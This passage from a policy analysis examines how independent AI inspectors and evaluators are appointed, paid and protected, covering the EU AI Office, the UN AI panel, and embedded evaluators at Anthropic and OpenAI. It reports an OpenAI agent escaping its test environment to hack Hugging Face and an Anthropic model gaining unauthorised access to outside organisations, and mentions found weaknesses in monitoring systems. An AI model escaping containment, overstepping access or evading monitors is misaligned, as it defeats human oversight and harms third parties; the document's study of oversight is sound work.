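In summer 2026 the European Commission advertised about 40 more posts for 2027, which would enlarge the Office by more than a quarter. *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) lists posts for technologists, lawyers, operations specialists and paralegals. The technologists would test models for dangerous capabilities and investigate possible breaches of the law. The Commission wants people who understand how developers train models, protect model weights and run data centres. An international inspectorate would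 need a similar range of skills.

The contracts are much less attractive than a permanent post. They initially last one year, and the Commission can extend them up to a total of six. This is a year less than the OPCW's normal limit, so Mantoux's worry about officials looking for their next job applies too. An investigator also depends on her managers for each extension, which gives her a reason to avoid a quarrel with Washington if they want to avoid one.

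EU law sets the pay scale for officials at the EU AI Office, and their salaries come from the Union's budget. Member states and companies therefore cannot reward officials through their salaries. However, the Office also cannot match AI developers' pay offers, which probably explains some of its trouble with hiring.

Applicants for the new posts must be EU citizens, pass a selection test and know two of the EU's official languages. A European engineer who speaks only English is therefore ineligible. The citizenship rule excludes most American, British, Chinese and Indian specialists, who make up a large share of the people who have worked with frontier models.

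The rule does have one advantage. Although the Office mainly investigates US companies, few of its investigators are likely to be US citizens, so the United States could not easily put them through the kind of loyalty screening it imposed on Americans at the UN. But the AI Office cannot reassure outsiders with a wide mix of nationalities, as UNMOVIC did, so the US and Chinese governments will see its investigators as Europeans, however fair they are.

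### The powers since August 2026

Providers of general-purpose AI models, which can serve many different uses, have had duties under the EU's AI Act since August 2025. The AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can request documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine for a model provider is 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

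Before August, the Office depended on companies' goodwill. After disclosing its Mythos model, for example, Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access, but nobody could have compelled it to. Virkkunen told parliament that companies would now have to answer information requests and, where necessary, give access to models.

The AI Office normally begins an investigation by asking a provider for documents and explaining the legal basis, purpose and deadline. If the answers are not enough, it can carry out its own evaluation, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. The AI Act lets it demand access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. It can also appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

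The AI Office's staff can do much of their oversight from Brussels. They could test a model and read its code without visiting the company, but they would learn less about undeclared training runs than an inspector who could compare the company's records with the chips in its building. They have no right to enter a laboratory in San Francisco, and the United States would have to consent to any search there. Their main leverage is the European market, because a developer that refuses to cooperate risks fines and restrictions on its sales in Europe, though it could stop selling there.

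The Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. In one set, the Office asked about security, independent external evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the Office.

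In October Virkkunen disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the requests concerned two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the Office thought them insufficient.

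Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that the Act mainly regulates models that companies place on the European market, while OpenAI's agent was still being tested. An inspectorate for frontier AI would need a clearer mandate, since some of the most dangerous events may happen inside a company before it puts a model on the market.

By early December the Office had apparently not fined a model provider or forced one to undergo an evaluation. Four months is too short a time to treat this as a sign of weakness, and a Commission official had said in July that the Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with providers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for strict enforcement, opposed a slow start. She said the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement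 Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

### Sixty outside experts

The Office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair. Under the AI Act, the experts must be independent of AI providers, may not take instructions from anyone in their panel work, and must publish a declaration of their interests.

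The panel's most important power is the "qualified alert". If its members have reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk in the Union, they can formally warn the AI Office, which may then request information or evaluate the model. The panel can do neither itself, and the Office does not have to act on a warning.

An alert could still make it harder for the Commission to ignore a problem for political reasons. Officials who wanted to leave an American company alone would have to explain, at least to each other, why they had disregarded a written warning from independent scientists. The experts have careers elsewhere, so they depend less on the Commission than a staff member waiting for a one-year contract extension. An AI inspectorate could use a similar panel to raise concerns that its own management had avoided.

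### Pressure on the Commission

So far the United States has objected mainly to two other EU laws: the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act, which limits the market power of large technology companies. But the Commission enforces both of these laws and the AI Act, often against the same companies.

In July 2026 the Commission fined Google 890 million euros under the Digital Markets Act. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies, and CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* reported that he planned a trade investigation, which could lead to tariffs. He had apparently not formally opened it by late November, when a Townhall opinion column, *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026), was still urging him to do so.

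The American government has also used the courts. In September the Justice Department applied to support the social media platform X in its challenge to a 120 million euro fine under the Digital Services Act, according to Boston 25 News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X*. This is a more acceptable way to oppose a regulator than a tariff threat, because the government has to give legal reasons and the EU's judges decide whether they are valid.

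Some evidence suggests that the threats have worked. The Financial Times reported that they had influenced how the Commission handled cases against American companies over the previous 18 months and exposed internal divisions over how firmly to apply the rules. One European official told the newspaper that Brussels was not stupid and avoided needless provocations over technology. Anthony Whelan, the Commission's most senior competition official, denied that geopolitical pressure kept it from opening investigations, according to Mediafax's *UE vrea să restricționeze accesul copiilor la rețelele sociale*.

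The fine on Google and the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic partly support Whelan, since a thoroughly intimidated Commission would have done neither. But outsiders can see only the cases the Commission opens. If a senior official quietly decides not to start an investigation, courts and newspapers have nothing to examine, and no rule about outside instructions would prevent that decision.

Member states can apply pressure too. In 2023, during the negotiations over the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for the largest models with self-regulation, partly to protect European developers. That was ordinary lobbying over a law, and there is no public evidence that a government has tried to instruct AI Office staff. However, governments help set the Union's budget, and the 40 new posts depend on the budgets for 2027 and 2028–2034. Member states also sit on the AI Board,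 which the Office must consult before it evaluates a model.

Some governments may want more enforcement because they would gain from the fines. A Townhall column quotes the French Europe minister, Benjamin Haddad, describing a multibillion-dollar fine on Google as "a new revenue stream" that could reduce member states' contributions to the EU. The column is openly hostile to the EU, but a remark like this would help any company that wanted to portray a fine as a tax. An inspector's reputation suffers as much when a government gains from a finding of guilt as when it gains from a finding of innocence. States could avoid this problem in an AI inspectorate by keeping its fines out of the budgets of the governments that supervise it.

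### Pressure on individual officials

On 23 December 2025, the United States imposed visa bans on five Europeans, including Thierry Breton, the French commissioner who oversaw digital policy from 2019 to 2024. The others worked for private groups that study or report harmful online content. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused the five of leading "organized efforts to coerce American platforms" to suppress American viewpoints, according to DW. Another American official called Breton the "mastermind" of the Digital Services Act, and Breton called the ban a witch hunt.

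The bans came less than three weeks after the fine on X, although Breton had left the Commission more than a year earlier. His case does not show that Washington will punish an ordinary investigator, because he was a politician rather than a member of staff, and his public quarrels with X's owner, Elon Musk, had made him unusually prominent. But Cyprus Mail's *US targets former EU commissioner, activists with visa bans over alleged censorship* (2025) cites a Reuters report from that August that American officials were considering sanctions on officials responsible for the Digital Services Act.

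Ordinary Commission staff have already lost some of their anonymity. In February 2026, a European Parliament committee heard from four of the five people under the bans. One of them, Josephine Ballon of the German group HateAid, described a US House Judiciary Committee report that reproduced thousands of pages of emails from online platforms. She said the House committee had removed the names of the platforms' employees but left those of Commission staff (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Parliament Committee Confronts US Visa Bans Over DSA, Urges Commission Action*).

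The Commission could offer little in response. The European Commission (2025) strongly condemned the bans and defended its right to regulate. Breton told the committee that the Commission had also offered to help pay his legal costs, but he saw the matter as political and wanted European leaders to raise it with Trump. Even a well-funded lawsuit would be difficult, because American law gives the government wide discretion to exclude foreigners on foreign-policy grounds.

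A tariff hurts the whole Union, so the Commission can spread the cost and bargain over it, but a visa ban falls on one person and may last long after the Commission has settled the dispute. A ban would be especially serious for an AI specialist, because many of the field's best jobs, and many of her colleagues, are in the United States. An investigator on a contract of at most six years would have to consider how a ban might affect her next job. Breton's case could influence her even if nobody threatened her directly.

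A visa ban could also keep an inspector out of the sites she was due to visit. A home state could withhold a visa without making the kind of formal objection that the IAEA and the OPCW require. A treaty on AI inspections would therefore need to guarantee visas for accepted inspectors and forbid reprisals against them after they leave. The Commission could reduce the risk to its own staff by sending requests in the institution's name and omitting individual names where the law allows, although companies still need a way to check whether an investigator has a conflict of interest.

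### How the UN chose its scientific panel

The General Assembly created the UN panel without a vote on 26 August 2025. The founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for 40 members who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may have the same nationality or the same affiliation, and none may work for the UN system. Without the limit on affiliation, a large AI company could have placed employees of several nationalities on the panel.

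Candidates had to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep these disclosures up to date. The resolution does not specify which interests would disqualify someone or who would decide.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the UN scientific panel on AI. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed the applications. Secretary-General António Guterres then recommended a list of 40, giving "due consideration" to governments' nominations. The final group had 19 women and 21 men. The open call let scientists apply without their governments' support, but governments could still promote their own candidates.

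On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed the whole list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. According to the Inquirer, an American delegate also complained that the selection was not transparent and said that Washington would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence.

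Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated. Its representative said he had close links with Russian institutions and helped manage a leading state-owned bank. If so, his serving "in a personal capacity" offers limited reassurance, because he still depends on a government for his main job, as at least one of UNSCOM's commissioners did.

The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not reject one expert without withholding its support from the other 39. Voting this way made it harder to remove a doubtful candidate, but it also kept governments from blocking individual scientists they disliked, as Iran has done with IAEA inspectors. An independent committee that checked every candidate's interests before the vote could have addressed Ukraine's complaint without giving any state a veto.

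### What the UN panel can do

The panel's main task is to write an annual report summarising existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. The report must be relevant to policy without recommending particular policies, and the panel may not deal with military AI. At their first meeting, in March 2026, the members elected two chairs: Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel was due to present its first report in Geneva on 6–7 July, at a new UN meeting on AI governance.

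The founding resolution mentions no salary for the panel's members, so most have to live on income from elsewhere. Bengio, for instance, is a professor in Montréal and co-president of LawZero, a research organisation. The UN supplies a secretariat from its existing resources. Governments, foundations and companies, including AI companies, may make voluntary contributions to the panel's work, which the UN must publish.

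Governments have little control over what the UN panel writes. The secretariat gives practical help but does not direct the scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve the findings, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change line by line. The AI panel can therefore write more freely, but a government that dislikes its report can more easily disown it. Governments also keep some influence over the panel's future, because the Assembly may reconsider its terms in a review that begins in 2027, before the members' appointments end in February 2029.

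Britain's representative asked the members to agree on rules for using evidence and handling disagreements, and to publish them. The OPCW would have benefited from such rules before the Douma dispute. A panel that reviews published research can apply them fairly easily, since a dissenting member can point to the same papers as everyone else.

The UN panel's 40 members come from every region, so it can give governments a common account of what researchers know. This is especially useful to states without their own AI institute. The panel could also help a future inspectorate by setting out which capabilities are dangerous and which tests detect them. If Chinese and American scientists had agreed on those points in advance, their governments would have less to argue about when inspectors reported a result.

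The UN panel has no right to enter a developer's offices, test an unreleased model or ask for training records. If a company hid a dangerous result, the panel's members would learn of it only from a leak or someone else's research. They also have other jobs, and a scientist who spent a few weeks a year on the panel could not follow a training run that lasted months.

The UN panel's membership rules would not suit an inspectorate either. The limit of two members per nationality does little harm when the task is to review published papers, because a Kenyan or Brazilian scientist can read the same papers as an American one. But in a team of 40 inspectors, the limit would allow only two Americans and two Chinese, although most people who have trained frontier models live in those two countries. An inspectorate could instead limit each nationality's share of every team, and recruit more widely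 for jobs that do not require experience at a frontier developer.

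## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

While EU officials were sending written questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, private evaluators began working inside both companies. These embedded evaluators have continuing access close to that of an employee. Until then, outsiders had mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the research institute GovAI. No law required either company to give outsiders more access than that, so each chose its own evaluators and negotiated terms with them.

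### From pledges to contracts

OpenAI had already tried a smaller version after its agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. It let two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for safety risks, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigate the incident. Reuters reports that the investigation was planned for two days but took six, over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps.

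The investigators stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they also said that their worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had shaped how they drafted, edited and redacted their report. They knew that the next investigation would depend on an invitation, which put pressure on them even without a threat from OpenAI.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down and proposed embedded evaluators as the first step. He wanted them to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged the same day to give evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI soon promised them "editorial independence".

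Later that month, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord lists independent evaluation among four safety measures but does not specify how evaluators should work. Trump called it "morally binding", which is weaker than a legal duty.

On 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators might take company methods to rivals. One proposal would have company employees watch the evaluators at work, and another would bar anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at a second at the same time. The first resembles managed access in chemical plants, but it would make it harder for staff to speak freely.

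Each company disputed part of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. But it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions. One of the people familiar with the talks said Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October.

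### METR and Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had started work. Reuters reported in *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* that Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture.

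Anthropic withholds the architecture because METR also works with other developers. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, a French news report, adds that the company will generally try to share it, after internal approval, when an assessment really requires it. The six evaluators also must not share their work with other METR researchers, even those working with Anthropic on other projects. Anthropic encourages its employees to treat the six like a colleague who works on alignment, the effort to make models act as their developers intend.

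METR may publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories that it set in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was removed. These are better terms than most outside evaluators have had, but no law obliges Anthropic to keep giving METR access. METR has little protection beyond the embarrassment Anthropic would face if it ended the arrangement after an unfavourable report.

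The first report under these terms, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The evaluators could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

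METR disclosed the redactions at the top of the report and included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it, and METR acknowledged that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's reason for the redactions may be honest, since details of how a company uses AI to speed up research would interest its competitors. But an outsider would need those same details to judge whether the research is becoming dangerous.

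Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. The company is developing three levels of access, and METR is at the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level conduct narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is at this level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio wider access afterwards. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without permission, but their work may be redacted, and they can dispute the redactions in public.

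The arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture raises a different problem because Anthropic is paying its own evaluator, as Stanciuc points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Anthropic said on 18 September, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would test Anthropic's models and their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic has itself said that pooled or government funding would be better.

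Accenture also makes money from Anthropic's products. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to help large firms adopt Claude. Anthropic presents Accenture's work with such firms as an advantage because Accenture knows how they use AI. That knowledge would help in testing a model for misuse or errors at work, but a firm that helps clients adopt Claude has a reason not to report that Claude is unsafe. Anthropic said in its October announcement that evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency are critical because evaluators are useful only if people trust what they report.

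### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In September, Altman had promised employee-like access, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's staff will not have it.

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks from early December examining how well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behaviour. Its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

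Transluce takes no payment for the work, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies equipment and desks. OpenAI must approve each member of the team. It can ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can appeal to the company's executives and then to the committee.

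The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious weakness. The agent that hacked Hugging Face was still in testing, so an evaluator under this agreement might have found the problem beforehand but been unable to tell the public. Being able to appeal to the committee is better than having no appeal, since the committee could act on the warning, but it belongs to the foundation that controls OpenAI. An OPCW official, by contrast, sends findings to an organisation that does not own the plant being inspected.

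Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces the main terms. Apollo will test four claims:

1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
2. Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model did plan it, the reasoning would be detectable.

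Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may redact evidence for Apollo's conclusions if the evidence is confidential, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

A rule like this protects OpenAI from having office gossip published in a report, but employees are most useful to an inspector when they reveal something that management would prefer not to confirm. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that Apollo may talk freely only with employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, they must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who wanted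 to report a manager's mistake would probably not approach the evaluators.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment's scope was narrower than METR had proposed in October, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.

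Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, is closer to a contractor. Its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers, who can use its findings to improve their models, though it will also publish some of its findings. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal may be a sign of independence, but the recent offer also gives Goodfire reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

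Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors' access was very narrow and that none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said interviews matter because employees tell outsiders what they are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments existed yet, that it expected to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors could ask to speak to people not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving assessors access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

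Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, argues that an investigation cannot be independent if OpenAI has the final say on much of what it covers. Mowshowitz thinks the four were good choices and the investigations are valuable, but he agrees that they do not meet Altman's pledge. He also noticed that OpenAI presented the agreements as a way to meet its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. OpenAI may well have met those commitments, because the accord does not define independent evaluation.

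OpenAI can end the assessments without dismissing anyone, since Transluce's access runs out after six weeks and Apollo's after four months. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller follow-up assessment in early 2027 but have not settled its details. Until then, Transluce has a reason to avoid offending OpenAI. The GovAI paper recommends continuous assessments with detailed reports at least quarterly, which would partly solve this problem.

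### The evaluators' own conditions

Evaluators set out what they wanted before either company published its terms. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter dated 18 September 2026, lists five conditions. By October, more than 200 people had signed it, including the AI pioneer and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The table compares four of the conditions with the companies' terms.

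| Condition in the letter | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators have editorial control and no significant other business with the company | METR qualifies; Accenture does not | Transluce has editorial control, but not over results on internal models |
| Several organisations cover different risks | METR, SecureBio and Accenture | Four assessors with separate tasks |
| Redactions protect only critical interests, such as intellectual property and security | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute publicly | Transluce must consider requests covering any non-public information |
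| Access matches that of senior employees who do similar work | Close for METR, except for model architecture | Transluce says its access is not comparable |

The remaining condition is that evaluators are protected from retaliation, including lawsuits, and keep their funding after an unflattering report. Transluce's published terms include no such promise. METR and Transluce are less likely than Accenture to lose funding over such a report, because neither takes the developer's money for the assessment.

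Anthropic comes closer to meeting the letter's terms than OpenAI does, but those terms would not have prevented the redactions in METR's November report. They allow companies to protect critical intellectual property, and Anthropic could argue that it made the redactions for that reason. Under a stricter rule, someone other than the company would have to decide whether a secret was important enough to withhold.

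Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the letter in a personal capacity, and his organisation then accepted terms much weaker than those the letter called for. He may have judged, sensibly, that six weeks of limited access were better than none. But his decision shows how little bargaining power evaluators have when the company can invite someone else.

### METR's money, staff and ties

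METR is the only evaluator that works inside both companies, so its independence matters most. METR says it accepts no compensation for risk assessments, though developers provide access and tokens, in effect free use of their models. In August, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Its finances could therefore survive the loss of a developer's goodwill, but it would still need the developer to give it access to unreleased models.

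Accenture expects to invest $1 billion over five years, or at least $200 million a year, and Anthropic plans to match it. Much of the future capacity for embedded evaluation may therefore belong to a firm with a commercial interest in the result.

METR has few people to do this work. It placed six at Anthropic, and two took part in the Hugging Face investigation. Later, one METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system. By comparison, the EU AI Office's safety unit has about 40 people, which the office considers too few.

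Evaluation teams are so small that they have to leave much of the reading to AI. The Hugging Face investigators had so much material that they gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had much worse judgment than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' results often missed key details or were wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. An evaluator who cannot check the evidence personally may overlook something even if nobody has influenced the report. Using a developer's model to help judge that developer is also risky, though METR could reduce the risk by comparing models from several companies.

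METR is also close to the people it assesses. Its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, and METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. Knowing a company for a long time helps evaluators understand its complicated systems, but it can also make them reluctant to think badly of the people they know there.

METR can reasonably point to its record in its defence. In 2026 it found new vulnerabilities in both companies' monitoring systems and reported that it had. It also prominently disclosed Anthropic's redactions. This suggests METR is conscientious, but it does not show whether METR would publish a finding serious enough to end all its access.

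### Which pressures a public employer would remove

A developer can pressure evaluators in the same six ways a government can: through appointment, pay, future job prospects, access, reprisals and control of the report. The developer would lose some of these means if the evaluators worked for a public body with its own budget and a legal right of entry.

The public body would appoint the inspectors itself. It could let companies object to individuals for stated reasons and still choose the replacements. OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for security risks and conflicts of interest, which is reasonable. However, a developer dissatisfied with an evaluator can also go to a different organisation, whereas a state that objects to an IAEA inspector still has to deal with the IAEA.

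Public funding would remove the conflict of interest in Accenture's case. METR and Transluce have avoided such a conflict by not taking payment from the companies for these assessments, but a system covering every frontier developer could hardly rely on donations. A donor may also own shares in a developer, so evaluators should disclose their funders.

A public employer would make the greatest difference to access. According to Clubic, Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom financial regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. A bank examiner works for the regulator and cannot be sent away by the bank for finding too much, whereas Anthropic's and OpenAI's evaluators have access only as long as the companies allow it. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who also signed the letter, told Reuters that evaluators know their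 privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

Private evaluators also lack functional immunity. Reuters saw a contract that could bar an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If the firm published it anyway, the developer could sue. International civil servants are better protected, though they too have to keep secrets.

Trade secrets would remain a problem no matter who employed the evaluators. A public inspectorate could decide what to redact instead of leaving that to the company, but it would still have to keep some evidence from the public and from rival developers. Developers also have good reason to ask how well an evaluator protects its own systems. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole an access key for public models and spent a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers tried to reach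 internal data through a part of its systems that METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive in either case, but it called both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security.

Experts would still be scarce if a public body employed them, and they could still want to work for a developer later. OpenAI's protocols for assessors provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, and a public body would need similar rules.

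Even well-protected inspectors would have to decide what counts as evidence of danger. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, argues that talk of auditing is premature. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Developers report results on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. She also points out that companies seldom make safety claims precise enough to verify or refute.

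Cotra's argument is a reason to publish more evidence while the methods are developing, so that other researchers can challenge an evaluator's judgment. It is a weaker reason to delay inspection, because inspectors can check some facts without a theory of alignment, such as whether a training run took place, whether a monitoring system was switched on or whether a company reported an incident. Public inspectors could begin with these facts and leave broader judgments about risk to a report that several groups could examine.

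### The developers' plan for a standards authority

*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes the developers' own plan for the missing standards, relaying a report by The Information that Stan's publication had not verified. The three companies reportedly hope to launch the authority by early 2027. They modelled it on FINRA, the Wall Street self-regulator on which Hassabis had based his own plan in July. It would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and it would certify outside auditors.

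The companies first wanted federal oversight. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, so the new authority would start without the government oversight that FINRA has. The report does not describe what the authority could do to a member that broke its rules. Bill Gates and others have said that self-regulation is not enough for AI.

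Such an authority could still improve on the present contracts. If all members paid into a common fund and the authority assigned the evaluators, no developer could choose a lenient evaluator or punish a strict one by not inviting it back. Common rules on access would also mean that evaluators didn't have to bargain with each company separately. But the members would control the certificate that evaluators needed to get work, so an evaluator that angered the industry could lose every client at once.

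The AI Evaluator Forum has a competing standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for evaluators. Transluce plans to use it to document the terms of its work at OpenAI. Evaluators have a stake in such a standard, since wider access would bring them more work and influence. A government that later regulated the field could take rules from both standards, but it would have to decide for itself who may certify auditors and who may withdraw certification.

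## Could international inspectors work inside a frontier AI developer?

Inspectors from a public inspectorate could have a stronger position than METR or Transluce has at OpenAI. But governments would first have to create the inspectorate, and the developers' home states would have to let its inspectors in. Politicians and researchers have proposed several such bodies, but they usually describe what the inspectors would check in more detail than who the inspectors would be.

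### What the proposals leave out

Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched the best-known proposal in September 2026. Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries had joined at the launch, according to the Finnish presidency's announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (Tasavallan presidentti, 2026). Stubb called for international bodies that could set standards, monitor their verification and bring states together when AI capabilities pass certain thresholds. Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, Anews reports.

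The appeal also asks AI companies to have qualified outside experts assess models with enough access to judge the risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). But the companies could claim to meet this request with the evaluators they already invite. The Finnish announcement does not mention the new body's staff. Neither the United States nor China, the two governments whose consent an inspectorate would need most, signed the appeal.

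President Macron of France presented the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026).

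NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026) quotes Macron's summary, which lists three priorities: independent public assessment of risks, better sharing of alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers. A company could pursue all three without international inspectors. Libnanews (2026) notes that the French presidency's communiqué did not specify a timetable or penalties.

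In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would grow in five phases. National institutes would test models and then pool their methods, governments would agree on safeguards at summits, and the agency would begin to monitor compliance. It would try out audits and inspections of data centres only in the last phase. To protect trade secrets, Belfield suggests that inspectors visit only the largest clusters of chips, and perhaps examine only randomly chosen chips or racks.

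Belfield describes the agency's tasks in phases but not how it would be staffed. An agency that grew out of national institutes would probably borrow its first staff from them, as UNSCOM borrowed its inspectors, and would face the same suspicions. Belfield also thought the agency would most likely consist of American allies and exclude China, partly because of fears of Chinese espionage. Beijing would then have little reason to believe the agency's inspectors, even if they were honest.

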